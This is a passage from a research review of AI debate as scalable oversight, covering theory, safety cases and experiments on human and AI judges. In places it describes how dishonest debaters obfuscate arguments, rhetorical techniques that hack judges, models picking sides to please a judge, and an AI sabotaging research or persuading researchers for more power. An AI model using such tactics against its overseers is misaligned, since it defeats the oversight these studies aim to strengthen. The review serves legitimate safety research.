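Economists have studied a more discriminating kind of scepticism. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) reviews persuasion games, in which sellers try to influence buyers with verifiable information that they can withhold but cannot fake. One example is a furnace salesman with a chart showing that a certain model costs less over its lifetime than some competing models.

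A sceptical buyer asks about the models missing from the chart and assumes they are cheaper. If buyers reason like this, a salesman whose furnace is the cheapest will show the full chart, since a partial one would make buyers think a cheaper furnace exists. The salesman with the second-cheapest furnace will then also want to show everything, so that buyers don't assume his is worse than it is, and the same reasoning applies to each more expensive furnace in turn. Unlike someone who discounts in general, this buyer believes every figure on the chart and distrusts only what the seller left out.

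Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. A decision maker may not need competition if they reason strategically and know both the relevant variables and what the parties want. A decision maker who lacks this sophistication or knowledge cannot generally rely on competition alone. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and knowledge. In other settings, good decisions require both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

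On this account, scepticism is worth teaching to an operator who talks to one AI, because the operator can't rely on competition between AIs. A judge in a zero-sum debate needs much less of it, as long as the debaters' interests really are opposed. But two copies of one model might both prefer that the company grant AI systems more access, whichever copy wins the debate. If so, the judge would need an operator's scepticism on that question.

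Unlike the sellers in these games, debaters can also lie. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) considers two perfectly informed advisers with conflicting interests. The decision maker learns everything if the advisers cannot lie, and nothing if lying carries no penalty. Vaccari models the cases in between, where the penalty grows as a lie gets further from the truth. Each adviser then sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the decision maker learns only part of what the advisers know.

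When the advisers are evenly matched, the decision maker in Vaccari's model follows whichever adviser makes the more extreme report. Exaggerating harms the adviser who does it, so the one with the facts on their side can go further. A judge trained to penalise the stronger case would instead follow the less extreme report.

By analogy with Vaccari's model, a debate judge who gives refutations little weight gives debaters little reason not to lie, and pushes the debate towards the case where nobody learns anything. To prevent this, the judge need not credit much of what debaters say, but must give weight to what they can prove. Lipman and Seppi found in *Partial Provability in Communication Games* that interested parties can reveal information even if they can prove very little of what they say.

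### Judges who answer one small question

Irving and colleagues also treated debate as a problem in computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. They showed that a judge who can do only a short computation could settle problems that the judge would need exponentially long to solve alone, if both debaters play perfectly. One debater makes a claim about a long computation, the other disputes some part of it, and they narrow the dispute until a single step remains for the judge to check.

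The original proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computation than the task requires, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. Human judgement is represented as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. Its answers can be random, since people disagree. The number of questions it must answer does not grow with the length of the task, so a rater could help train a contract-drafting model by reading a few sentences of each contract.

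Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One model, A, carries out the review step by step and leaves out a study because of a clear methodological flaw. The protocol requires A to predict what share of people would agree about the flaw, and A predicts three quarters. The other model, B, may challenge any step. If B challenges this one, the question goes to human raters. A wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise B wins.

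The protocol needs raters who answer small questions well, not raters who are easy to persuade, because nobody asks them which model argued better. Suppose that, after a course in distrusting AI, only half of the raters accept that the study is flawed. If A still predicts three quarters, it loses despite being right. If A has learned what to expect from the new raters, it predicts one half and wins, but the flawed study then has an even chance of entering the review. The second outcome is worse because every debate appears to run as designed. The theory uses human judgement as its standard of correctness, so a change in the judges changes the standard, and no debate can reveal that this has happened.

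The proof assumes that if raters' answers to every small question shift by at most some amount, the probability of a given final answer changes by at most K times that amount. If ordinary raters lead to the correct answer two thirds of the time and K is 1, a shift of up to 16 percentage points cannot push this below one half. If K is 10, a shift of 2 points might. A mild general discount could therefore be harmless in a review that averages many studies, but lead to the wrong answer in a task that depends entirely on a few judgements.

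The result describes how the required resources grow, and is far from a practical recipe. Even with K equal to 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also left open what happens if the oracle is wrong about some questions. According to Carro and colleagues, theoretical work by Voudouris and others in 2026 showed that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. Operators who have all had the same training in scepticism would not be a diverse jury in the relevant sense.

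### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Narrowing a dispute to one step works only if the honest debater can tell which step is flawed. It fails when the argument is obfuscated, meaning that neither debater can locate its flaw. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and found that dishonest debaters could often construct such arguments.

The liar picks a subclaim that an honest debater might plausibly make. It should probably be true if the liar's answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar asserts it to support the answer, then supports the subclaim the same way, with another subclaim. After enough repetitions, some of the premises are almost certainly false, and together they support the wrong conclusion. The liar doesn't know which ones are false either, so watching for signs of deception about a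 particular step would not help the judge.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. The honest debater says that a well-known test shows the number has prime factors smaller than itself, and offers a proof that the test works. The liar names some number X and claims that there is no such factor below X and none above it. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither can say which, because that would be a step towards factoring the number. The liar can likewise insist that some step in the honest debater's proof must be wrong without saying which. A judge might recognise the liar's argument as false in this case, since the proof is clearly easier to check than the number is to factor. Barnes and Christiano found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart.

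Selective discounting fails in this case. Suppose an argument has 30 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely to be entirely sound or to contain one hidden flaw. The judge ignores all rhetoric, checks five steps at random and finds them correct. A flawed argument would pass this test five times out of six, so the judge's confidence should rise only from 50% to about 55%. The judge is still right to give checked evidence full weight, but the evidence here is nearly worthless.

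A judge who distrusts every long argument will not fall for an obfuscated one, but may also reject honest arguments that are long. Barnes and Christiano published two partial honest arguments that each had around 30 steps, with less than half of the argument written out. They noted that the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a step to favour the honest side. If the steps are independent and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be 74% sure that all 30 are correct. Lowering confidence in each step to 95% reduces that figure to 21%, so a small discount on each step is enough to make the judge reject the whole argument.

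Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can justify trust only in arguments small enough for a random search to find the flaw, or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

### Doubt that costs something when it is wrong

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy by giving the job of doubting to one of the debaters. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. In most rounds, Alice earns a reward if she correctly predicts how Bob's next estimates will differ from his last ones. In the final round, human judgement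 replaces Bob's estimates.

Suppose that Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten and neither she nor Bob can find it. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 and she gains too little for obfuscation to be worthwhile. Bob can't doubt everything, however, because if he gives a low probability to a subclaim that Alice can show is true, she gains the difference between his probability and 1. Operators who learn to distrust AI usually face no such penalty for distrusting it too much.

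The human answer in the last round still has to be accurate. If Bob gives a 70% probability to a true subclaim and Alice correctly says that this is too low, a reliable judge confirms the subclaim and Alice earns 1 − 0.7, or 0.3. With a judge who has learned to doubt AI claims and confirms true ones only 60% of the time, she earns an average of 0.6 − 0.7, or −0.1, even though she is right. Such a judge also rewards dishonesty. If Bob is honestly certain of a true subclaim, a prover who accuses him of overconfidence earns 0.4 on average. Rewards grow from round to round, so the judge's errors in the last round affect the largest rewards.

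Even with perfect judges, the method guarantees that an honest prover wins only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, for some modest ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof that fails if any one line is wrong is much less stable. The protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical subclaims to a computer proof checker instead.

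This caution resembles general discounting, but it depends on an argument's structure rather than on how persuasive the argument is. The honest prover can also avoid it, because she needs to find only one stable argument for her conclusion.

Nobody knows whether trained models would behave like Alice and Bob. The proof shows that Bob has a good strategy that doesn't require much more computation than Alice uses. But the procedure for constructing that strategy needs the true answers, so it can't be run on questions whose answers are unknown. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, which had relied on a faulty definition of stability.

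### The judge inside a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. Their argument is that debate training has taught the system to debate well, that debating well means being right in all but a small share of cases, that further training keeps the share of errors small during use, and that the setting can tolerate the errors that remain. Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind.

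The second part depends on what Buhl and colleagues call good human input, which means that people, or models that imitate them, must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. They expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic errors, such as those from bias or emotion. This matches the weighting model, in which general discounting slows training if judges' impressions are random and reverses the training signal if judges share a misconception. A course in scepticism could itself cause systematic errors if it led everyone who took it to reject the same kinds of true claim.

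The sketch also shows how easily training meant for operators could affect the judges. It describes two copies of the system, one of which works in an offline data centre and sends back research papers. The other answers developers' questions and cannot run code, so persuasion is its main means of doing harm. Buhl and colleagues say that a full safety case must address the possibility that this copy persuades researchers to give it more power. Training those researchers to resist persuasion would be a natural response. But if they also judged the debates used in training, their resistance could weaken the safety case for the offline copy even as it strengthened the case for the one that answers questions.

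Some of the caution in the sketch comes from a rule that the company would use a paper from the data centre only if it passed every one of several debates. If each of five debates independently reached the right verdict 90% of the time, a sound paper would pass 59% of the time and a false one about once in 100,000. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since one misconception could lead all five to the wrong verdict. But the rule provides an operator's strictness while letting the judges weigh each debate normally.

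Buhl and colleagues would test the assumption about human input with trial debates on questions whose answers are known. They add that it is hard to say how much systematic error is acceptable, and that people may have biases nobody has thought to test for. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of alignment safety cases, objects that work on these cases rarely treats them as something to maintain throughout a system's life, as engineers in safety-critical industries do. Staff training is one reason a case needs maintenance. If a company tested its judges in the spring and sent them on a course about manipulative AI in the autumn, the spring results would no longer show how those judges perform.

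## Do judges decide better when debaters are more persuasive?

In the best-known experiment, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. But the researchers hid the evidence from the judges and gave debaters a way to prove part of what they said. Studies that changed these conditions have mostly found smaller gains, and sometimes none. None of the studies discussed here trained judges to discount persuasiveness, but two changed the instructions that told AI judges what to distrust, and those comparisons come closest to a direct test.

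### Stories that the judge cannot read

Khan and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2023 and early 2024, with models that are now several generations old. The science-fiction stories were about 5,000 words long. For each question, one copy of a model defended the right answer and another defended the wrong answer that earlier readers had marked as most tempting. Each copy wrote up to 150 words a round for three rounds. A consultant, arguing alone, could write 300 words a round, so judges read about the same amount either way. The 21 human judges never learned during the test whether their verdicts were right.

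| | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between knowing nothing and having the text.

The table shows roughly how much accuracy people would have lost through the bluntest kinds of distrust. A person who ignored both debaters would have been right about 60% of the time instead of 88%, and one who always sided against the more convincing debater would have been right about 12% of the time. The experiment did not vary how much weight people gave the arguments, so it can't show how a milder general discount would affect accuracy. It does suggest that these people did not trust the debaters too much. After debates they were underconfident, meaning that their verdicts were right more often than their stated confidence implied,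 and a general discount would have widened that gap. The AI judges, by contrast, were overconfident.

### Why extra skill favoured the true side

To make a debater more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write up to 32 versions of each argument. A second model, which had not read the story, then picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. Some debaters also revised their arguments after criticism from another model. None of these steps used the correct answers. The researchers entered 20 debaters in a tournament with AI judges and gave each an Elo score, a skill rating borrowed from chess. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent wins about 64% of the time.

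Khan and colleagues also rated each debater separately for arguing right answers and wrong ones. Debaters did better with right answers, and the gap was wider for the better debaters. Judges' accuracy depends on that gap, because two copies of one model have the same general skill. For example, with invented numbers, if a weak debater rates 20 when it argues for right answers and −20 when it argues for wrong ones, the copy arguing for the right answer wins 56% of the debates. If a stronger debater rates 250 and 50, it is 70 points better at arguing for wrong answers, but the copy arguing for the right answer now wins 76% of the time. When Khan and colleagues staged debates between copies of the same model on 400 new questions, accuracy did rise with the debaters' rating.

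The gap probably widened because much of a debater's skill lies in finding evidence, and a story contains more good evidence for the right answer than for the wrong one. Stronger debaters used more genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge had got wrong, and in 67% of them the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the matter. A more skilful honest debater finds that passage, and even a skilful opponent can then only try to explain it away.

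Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, the opposite of the result for debaters. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who was always persuaded would be right exactly half of the time. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models, which developers had trained to be honest, began as poor advocates of wrong answers and so had the most room to improve at arguing for them. Consultancy also had no opposing debater to quote the passages that a dishonest consultant left out. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had asked questions to draw out the key evidence but failed to get it.

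An operator who practised on consultants could therefore learn, correctly, to be more careful with a more persuasive AI, but that lesson would be wrong in a debate.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the tournament. Its judges were AI models, and Khan and colleagues made only one small comparison with human judges, whose verdicts were less accurate with two lower-rated debaters than with the main one. Accuracy was about equally low with both, although their ratings were 139 points apart and the higher-rated of the two was only 62 points below the main debater. People and AI judges evidently respond to different things. The lower-rated debaters were also weaker models, so the more persuasive debaters were also better at finding the right passage. And the models sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which makes any judge look accurate. The researchers repeatedly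 revised the models' instructions to reduce this.

Judges had good reason to discount some persuasive features, such as length. AI judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, and debaters who wrote more gained rating points. Khan and colleagues imposed a strict word limit, so the judges did not have to correct for length themselves.

### Quotations did better without the arguments

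A side experiment with an AI judge provides the clearest support for selective discounting. Khan and colleagues ran versions in which debaters could only quote the story, only argue in their own words, or do both. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone. On balance, the debaters' own words helped the wrong side. A judge who looked only at checked quotations would probably have done better than one who weighed everything, though debaters who know they may only quote will also choose their quotations differently.

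Ignoring the arguments and relying only on quotations would not have worked for every question. In 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, quotations could not easily show that the correct answer was right, and in 14% the answer required a large inference from the text. A judge who ignores all argument has to make that inference without the debaters' help.

Khan and colleagues also found that they could instruct an AI judge to discount selectively. Under their first instructions, the judge believed quotations marked as unverified just as readily as verified ones. They wrote stricter instructions and tested them on 150 questions by changing the marks in finished debates. Accuracy was high when they marked the dishonest side's quotations as unverified and low when they marked the honest side's that way, because the judge followed the mark whichever side it favoured. Selective discounting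 therefore depends on how reliably quotations can be checked, and an honest debater whose evidence nobody can verify is likely to lose.

The human judges' errors suggest that more distrust would have prevented few of them. In 14% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had gone along with the consultant despite having no plausible evidence, an error the researchers did not list for debates. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had misread the exchange or overlooked important evidence, so training in careful reading seems more useful for these judges than training in suspicion.

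### When the judge can already see the evidence

A fair objection to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* is that its title overstates the result by leaving out the hidden stories and checked quotations. Khan and colleagues provide some of the evidence for this themselves. They also tested debate on ten standard question sets, with GPT-4 as both debaters and judge and nothing hidden from the judge. On nine of the ten, the judge did worse than the best result without a debate. Claude 2, a weaker judge, also gained nothing from GPT-4's arguments. The researchers also expect that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

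Earlier results were no more encouraging. Parrish and colleagues reported in the titles of two 2022 papers that single-turn and two-turn debate do not help people answer hard reading questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* introduced the hidden passage and found that debate beat consultancy when people did the debating. According to Khan and colleagues, the paper found no benefit when language models debated. This is consistent with debate needing skilled debaters, but people and the models of that time differed in more than skill.

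Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's lead over consultancy was smaller in these tests. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not reliably beat a judge who answered alone. Carro and colleagues add that debate could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or when judge and debaters were the same model.

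These weak results make the conflict with operator training smaller in one respect, because a judge who does as well alone as after a debate loses little by discounting the debate. Discounting does the most harm when the judge depends on the debaters for information, and those are also the cases for which people want scalable oversight.

### People who begin with an opinion

Operators will often have prior opinions about the AI proposals they judge, whereas nobody has one about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. Two studies looked at judges with prior opinions.

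Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and half of whom doubted them. The participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued the cases and could cite reference sources. The participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

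Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% but raised the doubters' from 59.3% to 64.3%. The mainstream group was 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The doubters were only 4.7 points more accurate, a gap that could be due to chance.

The groups differed in the consultancies where the AI contradicted the judge. When the judge was wrong and the consultant right, 77.5% of the mainstream group and 72.1% of the doubters switched to the right answer. When the judge was right and the consultant wrong, 60.5% of the mainstream group gave up the right answer, compared with 39.1% of the doubters. The doubters were thus much harder to mislead and only slightly harder to correct, so resistance to false arguments need not bring equal resistance to true ones. A good course in scepticism would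 aim for roughly this result, but these figures are not evidence that such a course works. The doubters doubted the scientific consensus, not AI, the groups surely differed in other ways, and each percentage rests on between 40 and 76 sessions.

Carro and colleagues chose subjects about which people have weaker opinions. In one pair of statements about American policy in the 1970s, the country either banned supersonic passenger flights (the true answer) or paid for research and then concluded that they weren't viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each of the 507 participants took part in only one session. The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% came from 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again. Among 80 people who talked to a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

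After debates, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 switched from right to wrong. After consultancies, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. The debate group started lower, so part of its rise might be a drift back towards the 50% expected from guessing, but people who were merely guessing again would have switched both ways in more similar numbers.

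By those counts, general discounting that stopped every change of mind would have prevented 19 corrections and 4 mistakes in the debates. In the consultancies, it would have prevented 16 corrections and 18 mistakes, making almost no difference overall. A milder discount would presumably have prevented some of each, but the study doesn't show in what proportion.

Judges became more confident in both formats, but the increase was larger and less justified after consultancy. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without improving accuracy, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. Rahman and colleagues also found overconfidence after both formats, and more of it after consultancy. Operators have good reason to distrust the certainty they feel after a one-sided conversation, but confidence after a debate is some evidence of accuracy. When Carro and colleagues kept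 only the verdicts that people gave with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%.

The benefit may also extend to questions that were not debated. Some participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same technology, and 58.4% of them were right. People who answered the debated question did about as well, but 58.4% is close enough to 50% that chance could explain it.

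### Panels of judges

A company worried that a single judge might be too trusting or too suspicious could use several. Khan and colleagues pooled the verdicts of up to six people on each question, weighted by confidence, and raised accuracy after debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Carro and colleagues grouped their participants into threes after the experiment. The groups' majority votes were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, and weighting votes by confidence raised the second figure to 65.3%.

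Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% when small groups of people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. *Methods of defense against AGI manipulation* recommends a review panel, but on this evidence the panel would decide just as well by voting without discussion.

Results with AI judges were less encouraging. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that might be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models already knew many of the answers. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why their AI judges gained less than those of Khan and colleagues.

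The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. By contrast, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who really held false general beliefs. Perhaps the model was only following the instruction to hold the belief, and not the instruction to revise it. Even so, an AI judge instructed to be sceptical may interpret the debate to fit that scepticism.

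Panels of copies of one model tended to conform. In three-judge panels of Claude Sonnet 4 that did not have to reach agreement, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Lone judges whose instructions contained the true belief abandoned the right answer in 25.8% of cases, while those given the false belief adopted the right answer in 17.7%. In seven-judge panels that mixed different models and assigned personalities, 11.1% abandoned the right answer and 27.8% adopted it, so discussion helped the right answer spread. A team whose members have all taken the same training course might behave more like the copies, though nobody has tested that with people.

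### Persuasiveness as a clue to belief

Discounting persuasiveness loses information if models argue better for what they believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. They asked four models each question repeatedly, in different words, to find the position each model held consistently. They then had the models debate both sides, with another AI as the judge. The models won more often when they defended the position they held.

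Nevertheless, when another AI compared the quality of the arguments directly, it rated the same models' arguments against their own positions higher, especially for clarity and relevance. The arguments that did better with the judge were therefore the ones rated lower in quality. If that holds more generally, a judge might do well to discount how well written an argument is while still attending to how convincing it is, but that distinction is hard to teach. The study measures sincerity and not accuracy, because its questions have no right answers.

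Persuasiveness can also easily become a weaker clue for the judge, because a debater that picks its side to please the judge will not always be defending what it believes. Before each debate in which a model could choose its side, the researchers described a judge whose character conflicted with the model's own position. The models tended to choose the side that would suit the judge.

### A claim to check or testimony to repeat

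Suppose a critic in a debate about a computer program says that the program gives the wrong output for a particular input. One judge treats this as a claim to check and works through the program with that input to see whether the critic is right. Another judge treats it as testimony and counts the reported error against the program without checking it. How much the testimony counts depends on how much the judge trusts the critic.

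General discounting leads the judge who relies on testimony to give the remark less weight, even when the remark is sound. The judge who checks can distrust the critic completely and still be convinced, because the program's output doesn't depend on who pointed it out. If operators learn to check when they are suspicious, much of the conflict with debate disappears.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* looked at which of these things AI judges do. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic of the same strength said whether it agreed. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the answer, judged whether the answer was right. In the consultancy version, there was no critic and the proposer defended its own answer, whereas consultants in the other experiments had to defend an answer they were assigned.

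The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages an F1 score for wrong answers with one for right answers. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of wrong answers the judge caught with how often it was correct when it called an answer wrong. The score for right answers works the same way, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. The last two columns give the share of a judge's correct verdicts, in a reviewed sample, that it reached by working out the matter for itself.

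| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's lead over consultancy (points) | Checked under consultancy | Checked under debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

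Debate helped in the first three pairings. In the last two, the differences were small and could easily be due to chance, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. The researchers conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check.

The evidence is better for the first condition than for the second. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better at classifying answers than the judge was alone, so it could not have helped even a judge who checked every word. In the three where debate worked, judges scored within three points of the critic, as they would have if they had copied it without checking anything. Because the two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, these results cannot separate their effects.

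A judge's own checking should matter much more when the critic is dishonest. The gpt-oss judge did far less of its own working after hearing a critic, but its accuracy didn't suffer because the critic was about as reliable as the judge. A deceptive critic could probably have misled this judge easily, though this is an inference, since nobody in the experiment instructed a critic to deceive.

One judge in the table, Claude Opus 4.5, rejected too many right answers when it saw only the proposed answer. Operator training might produce the same fault. Adding the critic's opening statement made Claude Opus 4.5 accept right answers 33.3 percentage points more often and wrong ones 8.5 points more often. Another judge, Qwen3.5-35B, had accepted too many wrong answers, and the critic's opening statement cut its acceptance of them by 35.0 points. A good critic can therefore correct both too much suspicion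 and too little, provided that the judge still considers what the critic says.

Most of this benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges who saw only that statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate at least 94% of the time in the three successful pairings. Adding a second independent consultant did not help as adding a critic did. The Qwen3.5-35B judge did about as well with two consultants as with one, and the smaller Qwen3-4B did 5.6 points worse. Debate also helped less when the researchers replaced Qwen3.5-35B with a judge as large as the debaters. Its lead shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the larger judge was better at deciding alone.

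Checking also has limits. In a trial on competition mathematics, a proposer relied on a doubtful reading of a problem about handing out candy and answered 300. The critic checked the derivation, found it sound and endorsed the wrong answer. It had verified the arithmetic but not the interpretation that the arithmetic depended on.

A judge can also look gullible when the answer key is wrong. In earlier experiments by the same group on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the answers marked wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers later reviewed all 1,140 tasks and flagged problems in 646. One task asked for a series of dates that included both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should have given ten days, but the test accepted only nine. Judges who accepted correct programs had been marked down. Measuring whether training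 has made judges better or worse will require a more reliable key.

### Telling a judge to be more suspicious

The judges in the table already had two sceptical clauses in their instructions, which were to treat the proposer's defence of its answer as biased and to work through an example before deciding. Two other clauses favoured the proposer by requiring a concrete failing case before the judge could call an answer wrong, and by having the judge lean towards "correct" when in doubt. For some of the programming debates, the researchers removed all four clauses and had the judges decide again on the same transcripts. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

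| Judge | Format | With the clauses | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Debate | 0.833 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Consultancy | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Debate | 0.837 | 0.839 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Consultancy | 0.777 | 0.753 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Debate | 0.787 | 0.732 |

The clauses clearly hurt Qwen3.5-35B in consultancy and barely affected it in debate. One might expect the reverse, since a judge facing a single advocate seems to have the most reason for suspicion. This is probably because the advocate was usually right. It could solve about 74% of the problems by itself and defended its own answers, so a judge that looked for faults had many right answers to reject by mistake. Telling a judge to check also doesn't help if it checks badly. In a sample of wrong verdicts after full debates, the researchers found the judge inventing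 counterexamples, often with arithmetic errors, and using them to overrule two debaters who were both correct.

Removing the clauses also cut debate's lead over consultancy for this judge from 14.0 points to 7.3, because those instructions had made the judge worse at consultancy. The researchers treat the smaller figure as more reliable.

Removing the clauses lowered gpt-oss-20B's score in both formats, most clearly in debate. Some of that drop may be due to formatting, because without the clauses the judge more often gave verdicts the software could not read. The larger Qwen judge's score hardly changed.

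These results give some hope that a judge who hears a competent critic can tolerate some added suspicion, but they are far from a test of operator training. The researchers removed clauses that had opposite effects, so the effect of distrust alone can't be isolated. The clause about bias applied only to the proposer, whereas an operator who has learned to distrust AI would doubt the critic too. The proposer and the critic could also agree and both be right, so the judge never had to doubt two opponents at once, as it would in the zero-sum debates that Irving and colleagues proposed.

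## Debaters who exploit the judge

One recent experiment with human judges suggests that recognising debaters' tricks does little by itself to prevent judge hacking. A judge would also have to ignore the tricks, and experiments that trained debaters suggest that a judge's defences become less effective over time.

### Detective stories with one side rewritten

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used four short detective mysteries with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent person, the one whom readers of a mystery website had most suspected. Each debater spoke three times, to describe the case, then to make the accusation, then to rebut the other side. Neither was allowed to invent facts, and the judges had not read the story.

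The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four techniques:

- Anchoring, which kept returning to facts from the opening speech as the frame for everything else.
- Verbosity, which made the argument longer and added one more supporting reason.
- Jargon, which dressed the argument in legal and forensic terms.
- Fallacies, such as straw men and false dilemmas.

Each technique appeared equally often on the true side and the false side. Including the four original debates, there were 68 debates in all. The researchers paid 369 people to judge one debate each, with a small bonus for picking the real culprit.

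On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but each was based on about 75 people and could be due to chance.

The techniques seem to have helped the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all. The first speaker won 70.8% of the original debates, 66.9% of the debates in which the first speaker used a technique, and 49.7% of the debates in which the second speaker did. The average of 8.6 points is half the gap between the last two figures. However, only 72 people judged the original debates, too few to be sure of this.

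Two features of the design make the result less damaging to debate than the paper's title implies. First, six AI models screened the rewritten debates, and the researchers kept a rewrite only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. Second, and more importantly, they left the opponent's speeches unchanged. The experiment therefore measures how susceptible judges are to unchallenged rhetoric, because the opponent was rebutting the original argument and could not point out that a forensic term meant nothing or that a dilemma was false.

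A more worrying problem is that, by Liu and colleagues' figures, only 37 of the 72 verdicts on the original debates were correct, about what coin tosses would give. The method was therefore not working even without the manipulation. Debaters trained on verdicts like these would gain almost nothing by arguing for the right suspect and several points by learning the four techniques. This is an inference, since the researchers trained no debaters.

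### Judges who noticed

Nobody had taught these judges to distrust rhetoric, but some noticed it on their own, which provides a natural test of discounting. After each verdict, the researchers asked whether either side's style or reasoning had seemed biased, which side was worse, and how. The table covers the 297 people who judged a manipulated debate.

| What the judge identified | Judges who did | Sided with the manipulator (other judges) | Correct verdicts (other judges) |
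|---|---|---|---|
| That some bias was present | 164 | 62.8% (53.4%) | 54.3% (48.1%) |
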